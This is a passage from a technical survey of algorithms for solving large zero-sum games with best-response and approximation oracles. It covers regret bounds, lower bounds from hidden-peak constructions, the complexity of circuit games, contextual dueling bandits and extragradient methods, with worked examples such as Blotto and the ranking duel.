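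The average α-regret after T rounds is at most (α + 2)RW/√T, where R and W bound the lengths of the strategy vectors and cost vectors. If player 1 has low ordinary regret and player 2 has low α-regret, the argument that links regret to minimax strategies gives both players strategies that are α-optimal up to the regret terms. The theorem assumes that the opponent chooses moves in advance. In a simulated game, the solver can keep player 2's whole mixture instead of drawing one strategy from it, so the opponent has no random draw to react to.

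The method needs many oracle calls. Each round may take 4(α + 2)²T of them, so with α = 2 and 10,000 rounds the bound is 640,000 calls per round and 6.4 billion in total. Garber replaces the loop with a projection based partly on the ellipsoid method, and *Online Improper Learning with an Approximation Oracle* (2018) reduces the number of calls further. The table leaves out logarithms and all quantities other than the error ε:

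| Method | Rounds | Calls per round | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and colleagues | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Garber, with the best regret | 1/ε² | 1/ε | 1/ε³ |
| Garber, with the fewest calls per round | 1/ε³ | 1 | 1/ε³ |
| *Online Improper Learning with an Approximation Oracle* | 1/ε² | 1 | 1/ε² |

Here ε is the error on top of the factor α, which none of these methods reduces.

### Multiplicative weights with a relative guarantee

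When player 1 has only n strategies, Hellerstein and colleagues avoid projections by using a form of multiplicative weights. Player 1 starts with equal weights, and each round goes as follows:

1. Player 2's routine returns a reply j to player 1's current mixed strategy, with multiplicative error α.
2. The solver finds M, the most that any pure strategy of player 1 earns against j.
3. It multiplies the weight of each strategy i by 1 + η C(i, j)/M, where C(i, j) is what i earns against j.

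Dividing by M makes the weight of the strategy that does best against j always grow by a factor of exactly 1 + η, whether payoffs are around 1 or around 1,000. The run stops when the total weight has grown by a preset factor. Player 2's final strategy mixes her replies with probabilities proportional to 1/M, so the larger the payoff a reply exposes her to, the less often she uses it. Player 1's final strategy is the one from the round in which he earned the most against Player 2's reply.

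In every round, some strategy's weight grows by the full factor 1 + η. Each of the n weights can grow by this factor only a limited number of times before the total reaches the stopping point, which limits the number of rounds. Finding strategies within a factor α(1 + ε) of optimal takes on the order of αn ln n/ε² rounds. Hellerstein and colleagues also give a bound with explicit constants, but it contains 8/ε² where their choice of η gives 64/ε². For n = 5, α = 1 and ε = 0.05, their formulas for η and the stopping point give about 53,800 rounds.

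Freund and Schapire's standard algorithm needs only about ln n/ε² rounds, but its error is measured as a fraction of the payoff range. Any method that adds one reply per round can need about n rounds to guarantee a small error relative to the game's value. Hellerstein and colleagues prove this with a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to n, and player 1 earns n if the numbers match and 1 if they don't. If player 2 picks uniformly, player 1 earns 2 − 1/n on average, which is the game's value. If she uses only k numbers, she picks one of them with probability at least 1/k, and player 1 can earn at least 1 + (n − 1)/k on average by always choosing it.

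When n = 1,000, she must hold him to about 2.1 to get within 5% of the value, which takes at least 910 different numbers and at least 910 rounds. If the allowed error were instead 5% of the payoff range, or about 50, then 20 numbers would be enough.

### Forty box games

Hellerstein and colleagues tested their algorithm on 40 random instances of the box game without precedence constraints, in four sets of ten. Two sets had five boxes and two had ten, with costs drawn from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 100. The searcher's routine was exact in this game, so the experiment measures the number of rounds, not the effect of oracle error. A known formula for the game's value let them compute the true error of each strategy.

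They compared it with Freund and Schapire's algorithm. To get a relative guarantee from that algorithm, the user has to shrink its additive target in proportion to a lower bound on the value. One version used the cost of the dearest box as this bound. A refined version used what the hider guarantees by choosing all boxes with equal probability, whenever that was higher. The table gives averages for the sets with costs from 1 to 10:

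| Boxes and target | Algorithm | Rounds until it stopped | Rounds until it reached the target | Hider's final error | Searcher's final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 boxes, 5% | Hellerstein and colleagues | 16,933 | 970 | 0.01% | 0.28% |
| | Freund and Schapire | 28,553 | 1,394 | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| | Freund and Schapire, refined | 11,723 | 1,033 | 0.01% | 0.42% |
| 5 boxes, 100% | Hellerstein and colleagues | 66 | 2 | 0.38% | 4.76% |
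| | Freund and Schapire | 261 | 3 | 0.11% | 3.66% |
| | Freund and Schapire, refined | 108 | 3 | 0.20% | 4.72% |
| 10 boxes, 100% | Hellerstein and colleagues | 104 | 3 | 0.77% | 4.20% |
| | Freund and Schapire | 1,290 | 13 | 0.12% | 1.41% |
| | Freund and Schapire, refined | 219 | 7 | 0.39% | 3.45% |

With five boxes and a 5% target, the new algorithm reached the target about a seventeenth of the way through its run. This was slightly sooner than the refined version of Freund and Schapire's algorithm, although that version stopped earlier. With ten boxes and the same target, some runs had not finished after three hours and were stopped once their accuracy had been confirmed. On average, the new algorithm reached the target after 1,180 rounds, compared with 3,470 for the plain version of Freund and Schapire's algorithm and 1,495 for the refined one.

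With five boxes and a target error of 100% (a factor of 2), the solver found strategies within 5% of optimal on average after only 66 rounds. One likely reason is the larger step size η, which the formula sets to 0.21 for the 100% target and 0.012 for the 5% target, so the weights move about 17 times as far in each round. A solver can therefore start with a loose target and tighten it only if the certificate shows that the error is still too large.

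## Games where a best-response routine is not enough

Both the ellipsoid method and follow the perturbed leader need a best-response routine and a bilinear form with few coordinates. Some games have the routine but no such form. Hazan and Koren determined how much a best-response routine helps on its own. In their model, each player has N pure strategies, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm can use only the best-response oracles and the routine for single payoffs. Each answer takes one step, however large the game is, but the algorithm has to write out the list of strategies in each query.

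"The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning" gives an algorithm that uses best responses to find an ε-equilibrium in about √N/ε² steps, ignoring logarithms, where N is the number of pure strategies per player. Without best responses, an algorithm needs about N steps even for a fixed ε. In Blotto with 100 troops and 10 battlefields, √N is 2.1 million and N is 4.3 trillion. The paper also proves that no algorithm using best responses can do much better than √N.

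### Keeping track of the leaders

The algorithm is a form of multiplicative weights. The ordinary version looks up N payoffs in each round. Another version looks up the payoff of one random strategy per round and scales it up by N, but this estimate is so noisy that the algorithm needs N times as many rounds. The total number of lookups falls only if the player has fewer candidate strategies to weigh.

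The algorithm can use the oracle to build a shorter list of strategies. In each round, one oracle call returns the leader, the strategy that would have done best against the opponent's moves so far. If only L different strategies ever lead, the algorithm only needs to compete with those L, and its average regret after T rounds is about √(L/T). It does not know the leaders in advance, so it runs many copies of multiplicative weights on the most recent leaders. The copies differ in how many leaders they keep and in their step size, and another copy of multiplicative weights chooses among them.

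When more than √N strategies take the lead at some point, the player also draws about 2√N ln T strategies at random before the first round. If all strategies are ranked by the last round in which they lead, latest first, the sample almost certainly contains one of the top √N, say x, which leads for the last time in round T₀. Up to that round, x has done as well as any strategy, so the player only needs to compete with the sample. After it, at most √N strategies still take the lead, so the player only needs to track the leaders. A final copy of multiplicative weights switches between these two methods without knowing T₀.

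If both players follow this rule, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The same is true if only one player follows it and the other plays a best response to the first player's past play.

The constants are large. For ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the theorem requires about 8 trillion rounds in the ranking duel with ten pages, while ordinary multiplicative weights requires 11 billion weight updates per player. In the Blotto game, both counts are about 2 × 10¹⁶. The result is useful for showing how the running time grows with N, but it does not give a practical solver.

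### A game that hides a peak

The lower bound comes from a search problem that David Aldous studied in 1983. A d-dimensional cube has N = 2ᵈ corners, each labelled with a string of d bits, and two corners are neighbours if their strings differ in one bit. Every corner has a height, and every corner except one, the peak, has a higher neighbour. The task is to find out whether the peak's height is even or odd by asking for the heights of individual corners. Scott Aaronson proved in 2006 that for some assignments of heights, even a randomised algorithm needs on the order of 2^(d/2)/d² questions.

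Hazan and Koren turn the landscape into a game in which each player picks a corner. Player 1 earns 1 if his corner is higher than player 2's and 0 otherwise, except that if both pick the peak, he earns 1/4 when its height is even and 3/4 when it is odd. Neither player gains by leaving the peak, so the game's value is that payoff, and an estimate of the value with error less than 1/4 is enough to determine whether the height is even or odd.

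Given a list of corners that the opponent may play, the oracle compares them and their neighbours and returns the highest. If the peak is not on the list, the highest listed corner has a higher neighbour, so the returned corner is above everything on the list and is a best response for either player. If the peak is on the list, the oracle returns the peak, which is also a best response.

An algorithm that writes s corners into its questions therefore obtains at most s(d + 1) heights. Aaronson's bound implies that s must be at least on the order of √N/d³. Listing all N corners would reveal the peak at once, but writing the list takes N steps. The best plan is to look up √N random corners and climb from the highest, since only about √N corners are likely to lie above it.

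The factor d³ matters at realistic sizes. For N = 2⁴², about the size of the Blotto game, √N is 2.1 million, but √N/d³ is only 28. A second construction has no such factor, but it bounds a single learner's regret instead of the time to solve a game. It splits the N strategies into √N blocks and hides one good strategy at a random place in each block. The opponent plays the good strategy of each block in order, starting with block 1. The learner avoids a loss of 1 only by playing a good strategy from the opponent's current block or a later one.

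The oracle can always answer with a strategy already on the list, so it never reveals a good strategy before the opponent has played it, and that strategy loses by the next round. The learner has to search a later block of √N strategies by trial and error. Getting the average regret below 1/2 takes about √N/4 lookups, or roughly 500,000 for N = 2⁴².

### Why Blotto escapes the bound

Blotto also has trillions of pure strategies, but its payoff is linear in 1,010 marginals, so the payoffs of different divisions are closely related. The landscape game lacks this structure. If all heights differ and we list the corners from lowest to highest, the payoff table has ones above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, apart from the entry for the peak against itself. This table has rank N − 1. A bilinear form with n coordinates produces a table of rank at most n, so every bilinear form of this game needs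 at least N − 1 coordinates.

Follow the perturbed leader still works with one coordinate per pure strategy, but then D is 2, R is 1 and A can be as large as N, so the bound of 16DRA/ε² rounds becomes 32N/ε², which is no better than having no oracle. The smooth oracle that Chen and colleagues assume avoids this because it computes the best response when each of the N strategies has its own noise, which is a harder problem.

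Having few coordinates does not guarantee fast learning when the payoffs are nonlinear. Any N strategies can be written as strings of log₂ N bits, and Hazan and Koren extend arbitrary payoffs on such strings to smooth functions on the whole cube. With these payoffs, a learner in d dimensions needs time on the order of 2^(d/2), up to a polynomial factor, even with an oracle that optimises over the cube. The functions change slowly from point to point but are not convex. For convex losses, gradient methods keep the regret low.

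### Payoffs computed by a circuit

In the landscape game, the algorithm has no description of how the payoffs arise. Suppose instead that it has a full description of the game, as a Boolean circuit that takes the bits of the two pure strategies and outputs the payoff. A circuit with a few thousand gates and 42 input bits per player can describe a table with 2⁸⁴ entries.

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied contests in which a polynomial-time referee decides between two players. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, credit them with the theorem that computing the exact value of a circuit game is complete for exponential time. A computer can find the value in exponential time by writing out the table and solving the linear program. Every problem with an exponential-time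 algorithm also reduces to computing the value of such a game. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so neither does this one, and this conclusion does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

Fortnow and colleagues give a short proof that starts from a small game. Take a circuit of AND and OR gates with known inputs. Player 1 claims that it outputs 1, and a pure strategy for him is a statement about one wire, such as "wire w carries 1". Player 2 picks one of these checks:

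- For a pair of wires, player 1 loses 1 if his statement is about the first and earns 1 if it is about the second.
- For an input wire, he loses 1 if he misstates its value.
- For an OR gate, he loses 1 for saying that its output carries 1, and earns 1 for saying that either of its inputs does.
- For an AND gate there are two checks like this, one for each input.
- For the final output, he loses 1 for saying that it carries 0.

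If the circuit outputs 1, he can pick a wire at random and tell the truth, and no check gives him an expected loss. If the circuit is instead a single AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, he must speak about each of the three wires with probability 1/3 to avoid a loss on the first kind of check. He can never say that the second input carries 1, so he cannot say that the output does without an expected loss on the AND check. He must then say with probability 1/3 that the output carries 0, which gives him an expected loss of 1/3 on the last check. The value of the game is negative exactly when the circuit outputs 0.

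An exponentially long computation corresponds to a circuit with exponentially many gates. The gates are arranged so regularly that a small circuit can compute the payoff for any statement and check, and this small circuit is a short description of the large game's payoff table.

This proof does not cover approximation, because the value may be negative by only a tiny amount. If player 1 accepts an expected loss of δ on each check, he can put a small probability on false statements, and each layer of OR gates can double that probability. After ten layers it can reach about 2,000δ.

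Games can be hard to solve even when their payoff rules are simple. In a Boolean game, each player sets some true-or-false variables, and player 1 wins if a given logical formula is true. Ianovski (2014), in *DValue for Boolean games is EXP-complete*, shows that deciding whether the value of such a game is at least a given number is complete for exponential time.

Blotto is just as hard when the payoff can be any efficiently computable function, as in the generalised game of Behnezhad and colleagues. With n troops and n + 1 battlefields, a player can encode any n bits by sending one troop to battlefield i when bit i is 1 and the remaining troops to the last battlefield. The payoff can then be the output of any circuit on the two players' strings. Ordinary Blotto avoids this because its payoff is a sum over battlefields.

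### Approximate values are hard too

Circuit games remain hard to solve even when an additive error is allowed. Suppose player 1 chooses an assignment to the variables of a logical formula and earns 1 if it makes the formula true and 0 otherwise, whatever player 2 does. The value of the game is 1 if some assignment works and 0 if none does, so a polynomial-time algorithm with error 0.49 would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

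Fortnow and colleagues showed that deciding whether a game's value is at least u + 1/k or at most u − 1/k is complete for a class called promise-S₂ᵖ. The promise is that one of the two holds. In a problem of this class, two advocates each give a judge one written argument, and the judge decides in polynomial time. If the right answer is yes, the first advocate has an argument that wins whatever the second writes, so the game between them has value 1. If it is no, the second has an argument that wins whatever the first writes, and the value is 0.

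A guarantee within a constant factor of the value is probably harder still. Suppose player 2 picks a string y, player 1 picks a string z, and player 1 earns 1 if z answers y correctly. If some y has no correct answer, the value is 0. Otherwise player 1 can guess at random, and with 42-bit strings his chance of earning 1 is at least 1 in 4.4 trillion. An approximation with an additive error of 0.01 need not distinguish these cases, but one within a factor of 2 must. This implies that if approximation within a constant factor were no harder than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes above NP, the hierarchy would collapse to that level, which most researchers do not expect.

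### Short strategies exist, but finding them is hard

The landscape and circuit games also have short near-optimal strategies. Lipton and Young proved that a list of about ln(N)/(2ε²) pure strategies is enough, which for N = 2⁴² and ε = 0.1 takes up about 61,000 bits. In the landscape game, the list can consist of the peak alone. The difficulty is in finding a good list among the astronomically many bad ones and checking that no reply beats it.

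Fortnow and colleagues show that a routine for NP problems, such as a perfect solver for logical formulas, would be enough. They run multiplicative weights without ever writing down the weights:

1. The opponent's past replies determine the weight of every pure strategy, so the program stores only the replies.
2. It gives each strategy a number of tickets proportional to its weight and draws a ticket at random. The NP routine makes this possible because it can pick a uniformly random solution to a condition that is easy to check.
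3. After drawing a sample of strategies in this way, it asks questions such as "does any reply earn at least 0.6 against this sample?" and narrows down the best reply by binary search.
4. It adds that reply to the list and starts the next round.

For N = 2⁴² and an error of 0.1, excluding sampling error, their bound gives about 26,200 rounds. The list of replies takes around 140 kilobytes, while the weights would take 34 terabytes. At the end, the program uses the NP routine again to check both players' strategies, and either returns a correct answer or, rarely, reports a failure.

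This does not conflict with the √N bound, because the NP routine answers questions about all strategies at once, while a best-response oracle only answers questions about the strategies on its list. If a circuit computes the heights in the landscape game and no height exceeds N, binary search with the question "is any corner at least this high?" finds the peak's height in 42 questions.

Requiring a very short list can make even an easy game hard. Behnezhad and colleagues note that it is NP-hard to decide whether a zero-sum game has an equilibrium with a given number of pure strategies, even when the whole payoff table is available. They study Blotto for players who can prepare only a few divisions in advance. In one of their examples, player 1 has 4 troops and player 2 has 6, three battlefields are worth 5 points each and a fourth is worth 10. Ties go to player 2, and player 1 wants at least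 10 points as often as possible. With four divisions, he can play:

| Probability | Battlefield 1 | Battlefield 2 | Battlefield 3 | Battlefield 4 (10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If player 2 sends fewer than four troops to battlefield 4, the first division succeeds. If she sends four or more, she has at most two left, which can stop only one of the other three divisions. Player 1 therefore succeeds with probability at least 2/5, while four equally likely divisions would guarantee him a probability of at most 1/4.

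The linear programs for Blotto rely on averaging strategies, which also fails here. Suppose each player has two troops and there are two equal battlefields. A player who mixes (0, 2) and (2, 0) equally wins a battlefield half the time. Listing the same divisions in the other order is equally good, but averaging the two lists entry by entry gives (1, 1) every time, which never wins against (1, 1). The best short strategies form many separate regions instead of one convex set. Behnezhad and colleagues search these regions and, when the number of divisions is fixed, get as close to the optimum as the user wants in polynomial time.

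### A bilinear form made from data

Sometimes data can provide a small bilinear form when the rules of the game do not. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) studies a search engine that chooses among K candidate rankings for each query. The engine can show a user a mixture of two rankings and observe which of the two the user prefers. The context is what the engine knows about the user and the query, and a policy picks a ranking for each context. The class of policies may be enormous, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

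Preferences can be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, so there may be no single policy that beats all others. But there is always a randomised policy that beats or ties every policy in the class, which the paper calls the von Neumann winner. It is an optimal strategy in a symmetric game where each player picks a policy, nature draws a context, and the rankings the two policies choose for that context compete.

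The algorithm collects data on m users in the first of its two stages. For each user, it picks two of the K rankings at random and scores the result as 1 or −1, depending on which wins. A given ordered pair comes up with probability 1/K², so the algorithm multiplies the score by K² and enters 0 for all other pairs. With three rankings, it enters 9 or −9 for one pair and 0 for the other eight. These entries are far off individually but correct on average.

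On the data, a policy affects the payoff only through the ranking it chooses for each of the m users. We can write these choices as a table with a row for each user and a column for each of the K rankings, just as the ranking duel has a table of items and positions. The payoff is linear in each player's table, so the game has a bilinear form with mK coordinates, however many policies there are.

A best response is a policy with the lowest total cost, given a known cost for each user and ranking. Finding one is the same task as training a classifier, with the users as examples and the rankings as labels, so the paper assumes an oracle that solves this classification problem exactly. In the second stage, two copies of follow the perturbed leader play each other. Each keeps mK totals, one for every user and ranking, and gets its noisy best response from the oracle.

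The final strategy picks one of the first player's past policies at random. To guarantee a win probability of at least 1/2 − ε/2 against every policy with confidence 1 − δ, the algorithm needs on the order of (K²/ε²) ln(|Π|/δ) users, where |Π| is the number of policies, and (K⁶/ε⁴) ln(|Π|/δ) oracle calls. For K = 10, ε = 0.1, 2¹⁰⁰ policies and 99% confidence, that is about 740,000 users and 740 billion calls, ignoring constants. Each call trains a classifier on all 740,000 users, so a practical run would have to make far fewer calls than the bound requires.

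The amount of computation grows with 1/ε⁴ because higher accuracy requires more rounds and more users, which means more coordinates. The ellipsoid method could solve the game on the data to many more digits, but this would help little because the number of users limits how well the data represent the real game.

Dudík and colleagues also give a gradient method that uses the oracle to project its points back onto the strategy polytope. It needs on the order of K⁸/ε⁴ oracle calls, regardless of the number of policies. With three rankings and the other numbers unchanged, it takes about 66 million calls instead of 540 million.

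### Contexts drawn at random

A learner that does well while the contexts arrive does not need to collect all the data first, but an opponent who chooses the contexts can prevent it from doing well. Hazan and Koren adapt their construction with hidden good strategies to classification, where the learner chooses among N hypotheses that each assign one of two labels to every context. The opponent orders the contexts so that the current leader fails on the next one. A learner with a classification oracle again needs about √N steps.

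*Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) shows that the difficulty disappears when the contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The learner does not need to know the distribution, and an opponent may still set the losses of both labels after seeing the current context and all earlier rounds.

In each round the learner sees the new context, draws one Gaussian random number for each earlier context, scales this noise by 4√(ln T), and adds it to the past losses. A single oracle call then returns the hypothesis with the lowest total noisy loss, and the learner plays the label that hypothesis assigns to the new context. In round 1,000 the learner draws 999 random numbers, even if there are 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses.

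The learner's regret depends on how often the close competitors, meaning the hypotheses with nearly the lowest noisy total, disagree about the next context. The noise makes them rarely disagree on past contexts. With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses and a million past contexts, the closest competitors disagree on about 17,000 contexts on average, or 1.7%. Because the next context comes from the same distribution, they rarely disagree on it either. Most of the proof is devoted to this last step, because the opponent's losses, and therefore the set of close competitors, depend on the contexts already drawn.

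The expected regret is on the order of √(T ln N) × (ln T)². Apart from the logarithms of T, this matches multiplicative weights, which updates all N weights. Because of those logarithms, with 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses and ignoring constants, the bound falls below the trivial regret of T only after about 4 million rounds. The previous method that worked with an oracle and an unknown distribution had regret of order T^(3/4) against an opponent who reacts to the past.

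Two such learners can solve a game in which each player picks a hypothesis, nature draws a context, and the payoff depends on the labels the two hypotheses give it. Each player picks his hypothesis without using the new context, so average results over many rounds are close to the expected payoffs of the game. Ignoring other logarithmic factors, reaching an error of ε takes about ln(N)/ε² rounds, with one oracle call per player per round. This is far fewer calls than the 1/ε⁴ the dueling algorithm needs. However, the learners must be able to see what the other label would have earned, while the search engine sees only which of two rankings won.

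## Methods between the two

Follow the perturbed leader needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The nested ellipsoid method works well for a tiny ε but needs an enormous number of calls even for a moderate one. Several other methods at least partly avoid both problems. Their running times grow as 1/ε, 1/ε^(2/3) or log(1/ε), except for one family that has no useful general bound but often finishes early. Most of these methods need more than a best-response routine.

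### Looking one step ahead

No rule of play keeps regret below order √T against every opponent, but a solver controls both players. If each player changes strategy only a little between rounds, each player's next payoffs will be close to the last ones. Optimistic methods treat the latest payoff vector as a forecast of the next one and count it twice when choosing a move. Extragradient methods compute a trial move for each player, then make the real move from the original starting point, using the payoffs at the trial point.

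In matching pennies, let x and y be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed ½. Player 1's expected payoff is ½ + 2xy, so raising x increases his payoff at a rate of 2y, and lowering y increases player 2's at a rate of 2x. Suppose both players take steps of size ¼ in these directions, starting from x = 0.2 and y = 0. Ordinary steps lead to (0.2, −0.1) and then to (0.15, −0.2), and the distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) grows by 12% per step. An extragradient step uses (0.2, −0.1) only as a trial point, then moves from the starting point in the directions found there. Player 1 gains by lowering x at the trial point, so the real step goes from (0.2, 0) to (0.15, −0.1). With these steps, the distance shrinks by 10% per step and is 0.025 after 20 steps.

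So the latest strategies themselves approach the equilibrium, while those of follow the perturbed leader tend to circle it. *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that this holds for zero-sum games in general.

The argument for the 1/ε rate is short. Let z be the pair of strategies at the start of a step, w the trial pair, z⁺ the pair after the real move, and u any other pair. V(a, b) measures the squared distance from a to b, and η is the step size. For mirror prox, the extragradient method that Arkadi Nemirovski published in 2004, every step satisfies

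η × (u₁ᵀMw₂ − w₁ᵀMu₂) ≤ V(z, u) − V(z⁺, u) + [E − V(z, w) − V(w, z⁺)],

where the subscripts mark the two players' strategies. E is η times the effect that the change in payoffs between z and w has on the move from w to z⁺. It is a product of two short moves, and the two terms after it are the squares of those moves. If η is small enough, the square bracket is therefore never positive. When we add up T steps, the first two terms on the right cancel from one step to the next, and only the starting distance V₀ remains. The average trial strategies then have a gap of at most V₀/(ηT). The step size does not have to shrink as T grows, so ten times as many steps give another decimal digit, instead of a hundred times as many.

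### What a step needs

Each step computes the payoff vectors My and Mᵀx, using one matrix-vector multiplication for each, then moves each player's strategy along its payoffs and projects it back to the nearest point of the strategy polytope. This method is called mirror descent. With relative entropy as the distance, a step multiplies every coordinate by exp(η × its payoff) and then projects. If the coordinates are also the probabilities of single pure strategies, projecting just means dividing by their sum, and the method is multiplicative weights.

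In the ranking duel, the projection rescales the rows and columns of the table in turn until they all add up to 1. With ten items and a start at the table whose entries are all 1/10, V₀ is at most 2 × 10 ln 10 ≈ 46. The square bracket is never positive for η = 2, so the gap is at most 23/T. If a projection takes 50 passes over the table, a step with its four projections costs about 80,000 operations. At a billion operations per second, the worst-case times compare with the earlier ones as follows:

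| ε | Perturbed leader | Mirror prox: steps | Mirror prox: time | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 s | 230 | 0.02 s | 1.6 s |
| 0.01 | 83 s | 2,300 | 0.2 s | 2.1 s |
| 0.000001 | 260 years | 23 million | 31 minutes | 3.9 s |

The ellipsoid bound becomes the smaller of the last two at around ε = 0.0007.

Projections are fast to compute only for some polytopes. Gupta and colleagues give a method for polymatroids, a family that includes spanning trees and sets of fixed size. Suppose two patrols guard three targets, and after a step the coverage probabilities are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. Valid probabilities are at most 1 and add up to 2. The method starts from zero and raises all three in the proportions 1.2 : 0.6 : 0.3 until the first reaches 1. It fixes that probability at 1 and keeps raising the other two until the total is 2, which gives 1, 0.667 and 0.333. When a spanning-tree game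 has a symmetric payoff matrix, one such projection can find an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, if one exists. For a general polytope, a solver may have to use the ellipsoid method for each projection.

A best-response routine alone does not give the 1/ε rate. Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games*, study the search for a linear separator. Player 1 picks a direction of length at most 1, player 2 picks one of n data points, and the payoff is their inner product. If the value of the game is γ, player 1 needs an error below γ to get every data point on the right side. Kornowski and Shamir prove that any deterministic algorithm that can only look up single data points and take the inner product of a direction with every point needs on the order of 1/γ² queries in the worst case. Algorithms that can also average the data points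 with weights of their choice need about √(ln n)/γ queries.

Averaging helps because player 2's best reply jumps from one data point to another as the direction changes. A soft reply changes gradually because it gives every data point some weight, which falls exponentially with the point's payoff. If the soft reply is sharp enough to keep the error within ε, the gradient of player 1's objective changes at a rate of at most L = ln(n)/ε. Accelerated gradient methods then need about √(L/ε) = √(ln n)/ε steps.

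Without soft replies, a solver again needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) considers a statistician who randomises over I decision rules while nature picks from infinitely many parameter values. Multiplicative weights against nature's best replies takes 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds, where M is the largest possible loss. With 100 rules, M = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 92,000 rounds. For ε ≥ M/√I, no method that uses only the objective and its subgradients can reduce this number by more than a factor proportional to ln(I).

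### Soft replies over trillions of strategies

A soft reply in Blotto gives weight to 4.3 trillion divisions, but a solver does not have to list them. Gupta and colleagues use product distributions, in which the probability of a pure strategy is proportional to the product of one multiplier for each of its parts. A multiplicative-weights update changes only the multipliers, so the result is still a product distribution. The solver also needs a counting routine, which sums the products over all pure strategies and returns the marginals. For spanning trees, Kirchhoff's formula gives this sum as a determinant. For rankings, the sum is a permanent, which a randomised algorithm can approximate in polynomial time.

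Gupta and colleagues note that optimistic mirror descent then reaches the 1/ε rate in polynomial time if both players have such a routine. Their projection method does not handle matchings between two groups, which counting does. Conversely, some matroids have easy projections, but approximate counting for them takes exponentially many calls.

Blotto has a particularly simple counting routine, since its divisions are paths through a graph without loops. Let λ(i, s) be the multiplier for sending s troops to battlefield i. The total weight of all ways to send m troops to the first i battlefields is

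F(i, m) = Σₛ F(i − 1, m − s) λ(i, s).

This is the best-response recurrence with a sum in place of the maximum and a product in place of the sum. A second pass, from the last battlefield back to the first, gives the marginals.

If the payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the method starts from the uniform distribution, V₀ is at most 2 ln(4.3 trillion) ≈ 58, the step size can be 2, and the gap after T steps is at most 29/T. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes at most 2,900 steps. Each step takes about a million operations, so this is at most about three seconds at a billion operations per second. Reaching an error of 0.000001 takes at most about eight hours.

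Elbassioni and colleagues draw soft replies at random from a convex set, using only a routine that tests whether a point lies in the set. Their method works for polytopes that have neither fast projections nor a counting routine, but it needs on the order of (n + m)/ε² rounds for strategy sets of dimensions n and m.

### Below 1/ε

No-regret play cannot beat the 1/ε rate, because the average strategy includes the early rounds, when the players knew nothing about the game. Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2011 that the error of the averages after T rounds can be of order 1/T however the players learn. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) shows that for deterministic players the bound also grows with the size of the game. The proof builds the payoff matrix while the two algorithms play. In every round it adds a piece that leaves all earlier observations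 unchanged but raises the players' combined regret by at least 1/3. Each round rules out about half of the remaining candidates for the hidden good strategy, so the construction lasts about log₂ N rounds when both players have N strategies. For N = 4.3 trillion and payoffs between −1 and 1, the error after T ≥ 42 rounds can be 1.7/T or more.

A solver can avoid this limit because only its final answer has to be good. It can multiply the payoff matrix by strategies that it never counts as play. The 2025 method of Karmarkar and colleagues needs 1/ε^(8/9) multiplications, up to logarithmic factors, and uses some of those multiplications to learn the matrix.

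In the simplest case, both players choose points in a ball and the squares of the matrix entries add up to at most 1. Mirror prox is safe with a step size of 1/L, where L is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. The new method takes longer steps, of size 1/L′, and after each one checks whether the square bracket in the inequality above is positive. If it is not, the step counts as progress, and on the order of L′/ε such steps are enough. If it is positive, the players' moves have revealed a component of the matrix larger than L′, which the method stores and subtracts from the part of the matrix it still has to query. Each subtraction lowers the sum of squares by about L′², so there are at most about 1/L′² of them. Setting L′ = ε^(1/3) makes both counts about 1/ε^(2/3).

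For players who choose probability distributions, the 2025 algorithm solves a series of easier games, each centred on the solution of the last, which raises the count to 1/ε^(8/9). *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) reduces it to 1/ε^(2/3) by reusing information about the matrix from one easier game to the next and adding a new outer loop that limits how much those games change. Kornowski and Shamir prove that deterministic algorithms cannot do better, apart from logarithmic factors, when the numbers of pure strategies are large enough compared with 1/ε. At ε = 0.000001, 1/ε is a million, 1/ε^(8/9) is about 215,000 and 1/ε^(2/3) is 10,000.

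These counts do not lead to faster solvers for Blotto or the ranking duel. Karmarkar and colleagues note that their result does not immediately improve running time or memory. The vectors are also too long when the strategies cannot be listed. In Blotto, the bilinear form shortens them to 1,010 entries, but M is then known from the rules, so there is nothing to learn about it. The strategy polytope remains difficult, and the theorems cover only simplices and balls.

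### Cutting planes with fewer calls

Each step of the ellipsoid method encloses the remaining half of an ellipsoid in a new ellipsoid larger than that half, which brings back points already ruled out. A method that keeps all its cuts can work with the exact remaining region and test its centre of gravity. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, a cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region in any dimension removes at least 37% of its volume. An ellipsoid step removes 0.6% in the 82 dimensions of the ranking duel. Testing the centre of gravity therefore reduces the oracle calls for each further digit of accuracy from 31,300 to at most 412.

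Finding the centre of gravity takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for other centres. The table shows how much computation each method needs to find a point in a convex set of dimension n inside a box of radius R, or to prove that the set contains no ball of radius ε. It leaves out constants, and κ stands for nR/ε.

| Method | Oracle calls | Other arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
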